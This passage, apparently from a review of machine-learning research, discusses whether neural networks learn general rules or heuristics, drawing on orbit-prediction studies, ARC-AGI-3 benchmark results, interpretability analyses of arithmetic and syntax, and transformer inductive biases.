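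A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass, m₂, hardly affects its path and can't be inferred from positions alone. To keep this from making the task impossible, Vafa and colleagues included two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses don't change along an orbit, so the model only had to infer how the force varied with distance. It also failed when the researchers pretrained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The comparison with the oracle is less fair, because the oracle was given the masses and distances directly while the transformer had to infer them.

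In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten numbers were forces. The models' estimates for the other 440 times were mostly poor. Newton's law almost certainly appears many times in their training data, so the difficulty was probably recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems.

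### How a shorter context led to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the transformer failed because it lacked three simple inductive biases. They tested each bias on simpler data, in which one planet orbits a fixed sun.

The first is spatial smoothness, which means the network should treat nearby positions as similar. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. Training starts with a random vector for each token, so neighbouring bins are initially as unrelated as distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had only partly learned which bins were close together. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the token vectors had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds in the model's internal map. A network that can't measure distance accurately is unlikely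 to learn a law that depends on the square of distance.

More data improves the map, but more bins make it worse. In experiments on simple waves in one dimension, the error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^1.33

where D is the amount of training data and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. An easier solution is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers.

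That creates a problem with the second bias, stability. When a network predicts an orbit step by step, each prediction becomes an input to the next, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better than plain numbers. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the input positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

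These two changes produced accurate orbits but still no Newtonian model. The third bias, temporal locality, made the difference. Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration from its current position, so for a short time step Δt its next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

The formula doesn't need any earlier positions. Its first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term adds the sun's pull, where a is the acceleration. In the units of these simulations, with Δt = 0.2, the pull shifts the next position by about 0.04 when the planet is at distance 1 from the sun and by about 0.01 at distance 2.

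Liu and colleagues therefore varied the context length, the number of past positions the network could use. They then checked how well linear probes on the network's activations could recover the force and the parameters that define the ellipse. The table gives the approximate R² of the best probes.

| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

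With a long context, the network apparently fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler did. A hundred points on one ellipse determine its shape well even if each is slightly wrong, so this method is less sensitive to noise than calculating the gravitational pull. With only two points, calculating the pull is a more direct way to predict the next position.

The network with the long context also predicted orbits more accurately, so anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the one that fitted ellipses. Fitting ellipses is a heuristic in the sense used here, because it works for any planet orbiting a single sun but would fail if a second star came close. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to generalise further beyond its training data, but they present this as speculation.

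The study does not fully answer the earlier one. All its orbits had a sun of the same mass, so the pull depended only on the planet's position. In the 2025 data, the suns' masses differed by up to a factor of ten, so a network would need at least three positions to work out how strong the pull is. The tests also differ, because a probe can show that the activations contain the force, but not that the network would generalise by Newton's law after fine-tuning on a new task. An accurate prediction from two positions already implies the pull, so it would be surprising if the probe had not found it.

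### Why local need not mean superficial

The force-based network uses as little of the past as an n-gram table with n = 3, but its calculation of the pull works for positions that never occurred in training. A procedure that relies on a short context is therefore not necessarily superficial. When the law itself is local in time, restricting a model to recent inputs can make the model more likely to learn it.

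Models trained on local facts can also learn global structure. In 2025, Shahriar Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained sequence models to memorise the links of a graph, a network of points in which some pairs are joined. The models arranged their vectors for the points so that the distances reflected the shape of the whole graph, even for points that never appeared together in training. The researchers call this geometric memory. A lookup table built from the links A–B, B–C and C–D, by contrast, would store only those three pairs and nothing that relates A to D.

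Such an arrangement makes some hard problems easy, such as finding the first step from the hub of a graph towards the far end of one of its many long arms. With a lookup table, a model has to trace the arm back link by link, but with a map of the graph it can choose the neighbour in the right direction. The models succeeded on arms whose full paths they had never seen. The researchers argue that the usual explanations, such as a preference for the more compact solution, do not easily account for why the models form a map, because the map can be more complex than the table.

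Their finding weakens the assumption that a network trained on pairs can learn only pairs, but such a network won't necessarily learn a coherent map. The taxi models also learned from sequences of neighbouring places, and some of the streets they implied were impossible.

### Games without instructions

In all these experiments, the network learned about its world from a fixed set of records. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a trained model can discover the rules of an unfamiliar world by acting in it. Its 135 turn-based games come with no instructions, and people without special training have solved all of them.

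The scoring penalises trial and error. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for a level is

(human actions / model actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1%, so a low score may mean slow success as well as failure.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the benchmark. Coding agents compared the reasoning in each run with a written strategy for the game, and people checked the findings. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out how it fitted into the game. In one game, the player reproduces a picture by turning a bucket and dipping it in paint. Opus 4.7 knew by step 4 that one action turned the bucket and by step 6 that another applied the paint, but it never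 combined the two into a plan.

In another game, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while acting on the theory that a click teleported its character, though the game was about matching and pushing shapes. The first level was simple enough for the wrong theory to succeed, so it worked like an ambiguous training set. The second level required the real rule, and Opus never recovered. The models also mistook games for other games they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout, which suggests that it relied on how the screen looked instead of observing the rules.

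Some of these failures may have come from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's models after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. A model may then fail to connect two observations because its reasoning about the first is gone. This explanation fits OpenAI's models better than it fits Opus 4.7, because the Claude interface may already have had features that the version used for OpenAI's models lacked, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

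Scores are much higher now than in that analysis. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for that model in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, one for each harness.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Standard | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only | Official | 13.3% |
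| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only | OpenAI's own, with reasoning retained and old context summarised | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The Standard harness is the same for all companies' models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. With the same harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still far too large an increase to dismiss.

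Astra's runs also contain direct evidence that it worked out the mechanics. In its notes, it recorded the state of a game in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn and the player's position, load and direction. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which a model relying on blind trial and error could hardly have done. ARC Prize concludes that Astra can build world models of unfamiliar games, but notes that these games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

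It is less certain that the games are still unfamiliar to newer models. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. A model that knows the rules before it has acted has probably recognised a type of game from its training, so its success is weak evidence that it can discover a new rule.

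## Looking inside the network for rules and heuristics

Astra's notes partly showed how it tracked a game, but most tests show only the answers, and two networks can compute the same answers in different ways. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens. In "dax wif dax lom ruk", the first three tokens follow the pattern ABA, so the next token should be "lom". In "dax wif wif lom ruk", they follow the pattern ABB, so the next token should be "ruk".

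In one version of the training data, any token could play either role. In another, half the tokens appeared only as A and half only as B, so a network didn't need to compare tokens. If "dax" is always an A, finding it in third place is enough to identify the pattern as ABA. Networks trained on either version were nearly always right on new prompts like those in their training data.

Li and Webb then edited the activations h at the third token. They subtracted the average activations for ABA prompts and added the average for ABB prompts:

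h′ = h − mean(ABA) + mean(ABB)

If the network stores the pattern there regardless of the tokens, it should now answer as if the prompt followed ABB. This edit and its reverse switched the answer on 98% of prompts when no token had a fixed role, and on almost none when every token did. The high figure is strong evidence that the network represented the pattern abstractly. The low figure shows only that the network did not store the pattern in this form, not what it did instead.

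### Reading, editing and replacing

Researchers examine a network's internals in three main ways. They can use a probe to read a variable from the activations, or they can edit the variable there, as in the Othello-GPT study. They can also replace the output of a component, such as an attention head, with its output for another prompt (patching) or with an average or zero (ablation).

A probe may find information that the network never uses. Researchers can show that the information affects the output only by editing or replacing parts of the network. These interventions can also mislead, because removing a component (ablation) may damage the network in ways unrelated to that component's normal function. Researchers therefore compare the result with the effect of removing components they expect to be irrelevant.

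### How far n-gram rules go

The simplest thing a network could have learned is a set of n-gram statistics. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured how often such statistics reproduce a language model's predictions, without looking at the model's internals. Nguyen's n-gram rules were more flexible than an ordinary n-gram table because each could keep, ignore or generalise over any of the last seven tokens. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule uses counts of what followed those exact words in the training data, and another uses counts of what followed "the", then any word, then "dog".

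For each prediction by a small model trained on children's stories, Nguyen picked from 378 rules the one whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The rule and the model had the same most likely next token 78% of the time, or 79% with a different measure of closeness. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

These figures overstate how much n-grams explain, because Nguyen chose the best rule after seeing the model's prediction. A single fixed procedure, which used the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens found in the training data, matched the model only 57% of the time. The rest of the agreement depends on choosing the right rule for each case, and n-gram counts don't explain how a model would choose it. Nguyen therefore calls the results a description and not an explanation.

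Agreement with n-gram rules also doesn't show that the model works by counting. A network that applies a grammatical rule will continue "the dogs" with a plural verb, and so will an n-gram table. Predictions that varied little across five training runs tended to be close to some n-gram rule, even when the context was rare, so n-grams best describe the model's more stable predictions. Nguyen considers it clear that current language models go well beyond such rules, for instance when they write a long rhyming poem on request.

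### Copying any token

An induction head also predicts the next token from which token followed which, but it takes this information from the prompt. If a prompt contains "blicket zorp" and later ends in "blicket", the head predicts "zorp". Researchers at Anthropic described the mechanism in 2021 and 2022. It needs two attention steps in different layers.

1. At every position, an attention head looks one place back and adds information about the previous token. The vector for "zorp" now also records that "blicket" came before it.
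2. At the final "blicket", the induction head searches for a position that records "blicket" as the previous token. It finds "zorp" and copies it to the output.

An induction head predicts from a pair of neighbouring tokens, but its procedure works for any pair, including one that never occurred in training, so it follows a rule over variables, though a shallow one. It would complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", which Marcus's recurrent network failed to do, because "blicket" followed the earlier "a". It could not complete "one blicket is a" in the same way, since that sentence has no earlier "a". A model could therefore complete Marcus's sentence correctly by copying, without having learned the pattern "an x is an x".

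### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the complete procedure that small transformers had learned for modular addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes their network as a one-layer transformer. The network added numbers from 0 to 112, with totals wrapping round to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

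The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. First, the network represents a and b by the cosine and sine of ωa and ωb, where ω = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines them with the standard identities:

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb)

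Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)). For 100 + 20 and c = 7, a + b − c is 113, which corresponds to a whole number of turns round the circle, so the score is 1, the maximum.

In practice, one value of k doesn't separate the correct answer clearly enough from the wrong ones. With k = 1, the wrong answer 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, 7. With k = 40, 8 scores −0.61. The network adds the scores for several values of k, and only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks use between three and eight values.

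Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the weights and activations and by removing particular frequencies from the computation. The procedure gives the right answer for any a and b in the range, so it is a structural rule. But the network learns a separate vector for each number, so a number absent from training would have no place on the circle, and the network could not add it.

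Few people would have guessed that a network adds with trigonometry, so researchers should be cautious about concluding that a network has no rule when they fail to find one. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) revisits modular multiplication, for which earlier analyses had found a dense mixture of frequencies that suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. The mixture appeared because those analyses used a mathematical transform suited to addition. The transform suited to multiplication revealed a simple pattern, because the network was multiplying numbers by adding exponents.

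For example, in arithmetic that wraps round at 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Divided by 7, 3² = 9 leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ = 27 leaves 6, so 2 counts as 3² and 6 as 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents to get 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which also leaves 5.

Networks don't all use the same method for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* notes earlier evidence that different training settings produce qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions attention-free networks that add without using these trigonometric identities. An analysis of one trained network therefore doesn't show how another network does the same task.

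### Arithmetic from many partial clues

Large language models appear to do ordinary arithmetic less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to answer without writing out any working.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured the effect on the answer. A few attention heads carried the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. The sub-networks that process each position separately then built up the answer there over the later layers. When the researchers replaced every other component's activations with averages, the remaining circuit retained 96% of the full model's performance, measured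 by the score it gave the correct answer. About 200 units in each later layer, or 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough.

Many of these units responded to simple numerical patterns. One unit in the smaller Llama was most active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second unit raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 165. The only number whose score all three raise is 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, so no single unit has to produce the exact answer.

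An automatic procedure classified 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operator as heuristics of this sort. The matching was fairly loose, because a unit counted as an example of a heuristic if the two agreed on 60% of prompts. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

There is good evidence that these units contribute to the answers. It is harder to show that together they amount to less than a rule, because the network for modular addition also sums partial scores, one for each frequency, and its sum is exact. The distinction depends on whether the clues fail to cover some problems. The researchers traced the circuits with prompts that the models had answered correctly, so the 96% describes how the models succeed, not how wide a range of arithmetic problems they can handle.

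In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum while the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. How a model explains its answer is therefore weak evidence of the procedure it used.

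The two paths, one estimating the sum and the other finding its last digit, could together form a complete rule, though not the one taught in school. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in a given digit, so if the estimate always narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, the last digit determines the answer. If the estimate is that precise only for familiar numbers, the mechanism is a heuristic. Tracing one sum can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator would have to test the model on a wide range of numbers.

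### Words and their roles

Language requires a model to keep track of which word plays which role. If a network represented a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words, it could not tell who chased whom:

v(cats) + v(chase) + v(dogs) = v(dogs) + v(chase) + v(cats)

A separate vector for every combination, such as "cats as subject", would solve the problem. But the network would need one for each word in each position, and nothing would connect "cats as subject" with "cats as object".

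Tensor product representations instead build each combination from a filler and a role. McCoy and colleagues use this version of Smolensky's formula:

representation = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler, such as "cats", and rᵢ is the vector for its role, such as "subject". The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid of products. The formula adds these grids together, and then W can stretch or rotate the sum and b can shift it.

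McCoy and colleagues illustrate the idea with pairs of letters. In the simplest case, A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the role "first" is [1, 0], and the role "second" is [0, 1]. The pair CA is then

3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1]

while AC is [1, 3]. Other choices of W and b would make these vectors look like arbitrary numbers, but the arrangement would still be there for a network to use.

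Zhang and McCoy (2026) show in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that this structure would explain why several other methods of analysis work. For example, a linear probe can recover the first letter by multiplying [3, 1] by [1, 0], which gives 3. The formula fits real models only partly. It explained over 60% of the variation in the vectors for simple sentences across the language models they tested, compared with over 90% in models designed to produce sentence vectors.

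### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy and colleagues look for this structure with a method called DISCOVER, which starts with a guess about the roles. They train the formula's vectors, W, and b to reproduce the network's own vectors as closely as possible. They then feed the formula's output to the rest of the network and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

For the recurrent networks that reversed lists of letters, the roles that worked best gave each letter's position counted from both ends. When the formula replaced the network's own encoding, each of the ten copies of the network got at least 99.98% of its answers right. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, as one might expect for reversal, but counting only from the left did not.

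The method can fail even with a more flexible formula. Defining each letter's role by its two neighbours gave a worse fit, even though it allowed 729 roles instead of 21. Roles that ignored order also failed for reversal, but they worked for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter.

McCoy and colleagues next examined seven large language models. They trained a new network to reconstruct the words of a list or sentence from the model's vector for the full stop at the end, then gave the network a vector computed with the formula instead. The network still reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly for all seven models. Because the reconstruction relied on a newly trained network, this result shows what information the models store and in what form, but not whether they use it.

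For sentences with more varied structures, roles based on word order fitted the full-stop vectors much better than grammatical roles did. The vectors therefore seem to record mainly word order, which a linear rule requires, rather than the phrase structure that a hierarchical rule requires.

The formula's vectors sometimes gave better reconstructions than the model's own. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy on the varied sentences was 96% with the formula and 71% without it. McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the models contain a noisy version of an exact symbolic structure, in line with Smolensky's view. However, the formula received the correct words and positions as input, so it may have done better simply by supplying information that the model's vectors had lost.

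### Substitution into the running model

A more demanding experiment used GPT-OSS itself to produce the answers. The tasks were arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in a different tense or as questions. For each task, McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the variable part of the prompt in every layer with vectors computed from the formula, and left the instructions unchanged.

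The best results came from roles designed for each task, such as "adjective describing the object". Under this scheme, the vector for each word also records the words before it and their roles. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "helped" includes "spy" as the subject. Average accuracy with the formula was within 2.36 percentage points of the model's own on all six tasks, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

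GPT-OSS had to work from the substituted vectors, so the small gap is good evidence that the formula preserves the information the model uses for these tasks. It doesn't show how the model works out the roles, because the researchers' own parser had already identified the subject, the object and the others. Identifying these roles is a large part of applying a grammatical rule.

### Moving a word by changing its role

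If a representation is a sum of parts, it should be possible to change one part and leave the others alone. McCoy and colleagues edited the model's own vectors by subtracting one pair of filler and role and adding another:

edited vector = original vector − old pair + new pair

In "−2 + 3 × −4", they changed the 3 to an 8, and GPT-OSS gave −34 instead of −14. Such edits worked 97.8% of the time. They could also move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", so the model responded as if the economists were polite. Moving a whole relative clause sometimes required changing a verb inside it from singular to plural, and these edits worked 95.8% of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

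To change a word's identity, the researchers usually had to edit only that word's vector. Changing its role was much less successful unless they also edited the vectors for later words, so information about structure seems to be spread across more vectors. In another test, on passives and tense changes, edits usually worked if they followed phrase structure and usually failed if they followed only word order. GPT-OSS therefore relied on phrase structure for these tasks, although its full-stop vectors had seemed to record mainly word order.

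Even successful edits leave open whether the model builds "cats as subject" from two parts or stores it as a single unit. To find out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs when they trained the formula, such as C in third position, and then tested it on lists or sentences that contained those pairs. If the model stored each pair as a separate unit, the formula could at best place the known items and guess the order of the rest. With n unfamiliar pairs, the chance of guessing correctly is

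1 / n!

or one in six for three pairs. The formula clearly beat this baseline for nearly all the small networks, for all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

This is the study's best evidence that networks combine fillers and roles systematically. However, it differs from the test Evans proposed, because the researchers withheld the pairs only from the formula. All of the pairs could have appeared in the networks' training data, so the result is about how networks store combinations and doesn't show whether they can handle new ones.

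### Variables in attention heads

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) investigated how the larger Llama 3 model assigns roles, with the ABA and ABB patterns that Li and Webb later used. Each prompt contained two complete examples made of randomly chosen words, followed by an incomplete third. The model completed the third example correctly in 95% of prompts.

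An ordinary induction head can't solve this task, because the last word of the prompt has not occurred before. Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that solve it together.

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third word of each example with the first two. They pass on mainly the position of the match, which shows whether the third word is an A or a B.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the completed examples to predict which of the two roles comes next.
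3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that fills this role in the incomplete example and copy it.

To separate a word's role from its identity, the researchers swapped activations between prompts with examples like "dax wif dax" and "wif dax dax". The third word is "dax" in both, but its role is A in the first (ABA) and B in the second (ABB). Swapping the activations at that position changed the model's preferred answer as expected from the change in role.

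Ablation supported the same conclusion. Removing the most important heads in any group quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while removing unimportant heads from the same layers had no comparable effect until almost all were gone. The symbolic induction heads also overlapped very little with ordinary induction heads (a correlation of 0.13), so they are not just the same copying mechanism. However, each of these experiments used only 20 prompts.

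The roles were not completely abstract either, because the output of the first two groups still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why language models sometimes reason better about some content than about other content with the same structure.

Li and Webb's small networks also developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two groups of heads. They applied the pattern by gradually rotating their internal vectors until the correct token was where the output layer would read it. A researcher who looked only for retrieval heads would have found none and could have wrongly concluded that these networks had not learned the rule.

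### Structure without a general rule

All these methods depend on what the analyst decides to look for. In DISCOVER, the analyst supplies the roles, and a rich set of roles can succeed even if the network uses a simpler set. For example, roles that count positions from both ends would also fit a network that counts only from the left. McCoy and colleagues can therefore show that some role structure fits, but not that it is exactly the one the network uses.

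The models already did well on these tasks. GPT-OSS scored at least 94% on five of its six tasks, and 76% on syllogisms. Finding role structure in ordinary code doesn't show that the model would still apply the right operation if the prompt redefined + as subtraction. It could represent both numbers and their positions correctly and still add them.

A network can have systematic representations and still fail on new combinations. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

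McCoy and colleagues suggest an explanation based on word2vec, an older system that stores one vector per word in a lookup table. In word2vec, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is reportedly close to the vector for "queen". This regularity comes entirely from training. If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, its vector would have stayed arbitrary and the equation would have failed. Transformers are more complex than lookup tables, and it is not known whether the same explanation applies to them. But the example shows why finding role structure among familiar combinations does not replace testing a word in a role it never had in training.

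## What the transformer architecture makes easy to learn

A transformer may fail to apply a rule because no setting of its weights would compute it, or because training seldom finds the settings that would. What a transformer can express is therefore a poor guide to what it will learn. The standard example is parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. In 2020, Michael Hahn proved that under two simplified models of attention, no transformer can compute parity for inputs of every length. Two years later, David Chiang and Peter Cholak set a transformer's weights by hand to compute parity for inputs of every length. They used layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each vector to a fixed spread, which violated an assumption of Hahn's proof. But they could not train a network to find such a solution.

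### Counting the bits that matter

One way to predict what a transformer will find hard is to measure how easily a small change to the input changes the correct output. The average sensitivity of a function f is the expected number of single-bit flips that change its output, taken over all strings x of n bits:

average sensitivity = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ (number of bits whose flip changes f(x))

For strings of 11 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 11, because flipping any bit changes the output. Copying the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1, because only flipping that bit changes the output. Majority outputs whichever digit is more common, so a flip can change the output only when the digits are split 6 to 5. There are 924 such strings out of 2,048, and in each of them, flipping any of the six matching bits changes the output. The average sensitivity of majority is therefore 924 × 6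 / 2,048, or about 2.7.

All three functions are structural rules, so a preference for low sensitivity favours rules whose output rarely depends on any one token, rather than associations over rules in general.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found that transformers tend to compute low-sensitivity functions even before training. They gave transformers and recurrent networks random weights and measured the sensitivity of the resulting functions. When they drew the weights from a wide range, the transformers' functions were far less sensitive than the recurrent networks'. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, sensitivity was low in both and somewhat lower in transformers.

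Untrained networks matter here because of a simple argument about probability. Suppose that training picked at random among all the weight settings that fit the data. Then for every function f that fits,

P(f | data) ∝ P(f)

where P(f) is the share of all weight settings that compute f. Functions that take up more of the weight space would be more likely to result. Training doesn't pick at random, but the researchers cite evidence that its results come close to this for several kinds of network.

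The results from their trained networks fit the argument. As they fitted strings with random labels, both transformers and recurrent LSTMs learned increasingly sensitive functions, but the transformers ended with less sensitive ones. On the parity of all 40 bits, transformers struggled to fit even the training data, while LSTMs generalised easily. But when the answer was the parity of only four of the 40 bits, the transformers generalised well, even with up to 20% of the training labels wrong, while the LSTMs memorised the training data and stayed near 50% accuracy on new strings.

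Bhattamishra and colleagues don't claim that the preference for low sensitivity directly explains the transformers' success with four bits. They also found no similar preference in transformers trained on two sets of film reviews, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to ordinary text.

The preference can also lead a transformer to the wrong rule. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) labelled strings of bits, flipped some of the bits at random, and trained networks on the noisy strings with the original labels. Suppose the label is "yes" only if three bits are all 1, and each bit has a 25% chance of flipping. If the network's input is 111, the chance that the original was also 111 is 0.75³, or 42%, so the best prediction is "no", as it is for every other string. A network that always predicts "no" is therefore optimal on the noisy data but wrong about 111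 on clean data.

Transformers in the study learned parity and majority over a few bits from noisy data, because the true function is also the best predictor on that data (for majority, if the number of bits is odd). With randomly chosen functions of a few bits, they typically reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy data without learning the true function. LSTMs also failed to learn it, even though they have a weaker preference for simple functions than transformers do, so this preference cannot be the only obstacle.

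### Why sensitive solutions are fragile

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute the difficulty of learning parity to how attention works. Attention averages over positions, so changing one bit in a long input usually shifts the average only slightly. To compute parity, the network must turn that slight shift into the opposite answer. Layer normalisation can magnify the shift enough, but it also magnifies the effect of any small error in the weights, so the solution works only if the weights are almost exactly right.

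They measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output T when every input stays the same and the weights θ move a small distance Δ in a random direction:

sharpness = average of (T(x; θ + Δ) − T(x; θ))²

For outputs of +1 and −1, they prove that as inputs become very long, the sharpness of a sufficiently wide transformer is at least about

average sensitivity / n

For parity, this bound is n/n = 1, the change that would occur if the altered network always output 0, halfway between the two correct outputs. The average sensitivity of majority grows only with the square root of n, so its bound shrinks towards 0 and the theorem predicts no difficulty.

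Experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits agreed with the theory. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for majority and for copying the first bit. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of the table of a random ten-bit function and used them to predict the rest. The completed tables were less sensitive than the original functions, and transformers trained on the completed tables had flatter solutions. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) mentions a similar link between low sensitivity and flat solutions for inputs other than bits.

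The theorem describes where the solutions lie, not how training reaches them. It covers encoders, which read the whole input at once, so it doesn't strictly apply to language models, which read from left to right.

Sensitivity may explain why writing out steps helps. A network can compute parity by writing, after each bit, the parity of the bits so far. For 1, 0, 1, 1, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means odd. Each step depends only on the next bit and the previous result, so its sensitivity doesn't change with the length of the string. Sharpness remained low even for strings of about 300 bits.

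### Where the network normalises its vectors

Layer normalisation also affects how soon a network finds a general solution. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) trained one-layer transformers on the modular addition task that Nanda and colleagues had analysed, varying only which vectors the network normalised.

Of these four groups, networks that normalised the input to the sub-network after attention generalised first. Next were those that normalised the inputs to both attention and the sub-network, then those that normalised only the input to attention, and finally those without any normalisation. All four eventually developed the periodic structure of the method that adds numbers as angles on a circle, so the placement of normalisation affected how soon they learned the method but not which method they learned.

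The likely reason is that normalisation prevents the network from using the lengths of its vectors to memorise. Singh and colleagues trained a network without normalisation and measured, at each step, how much its training error rose if they removed the length of the vectors entering the sub-network. The increase was much larger while the network was memorising and shrank as it began to generalise, so memorisation had relied on the vectors' lengths.

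Normalising can also hinder generalisation. Attention compares a "query" vector from one position with "key" vectors from others to determine how much information to take from each. When the researchers normalised only the inputs to the queries and keys, the network did not generalise within 10,000 passes through the training data. Its attention was more concentrated, but adding two numbers on the circle requires information from both positions.

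An evaluator who stopped all the runs at the same early point could therefore conclude that one design learns the rule and another doesn't, when the second is only slower. These results come from networks of one and three layers on a single task. *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers* (Singhal and Kim, 2025) reports that, in other transformers, the effect of normalisation on learning and memorisation depends on whether it comes before or after each sub-layer.

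### The lowest-degree solution

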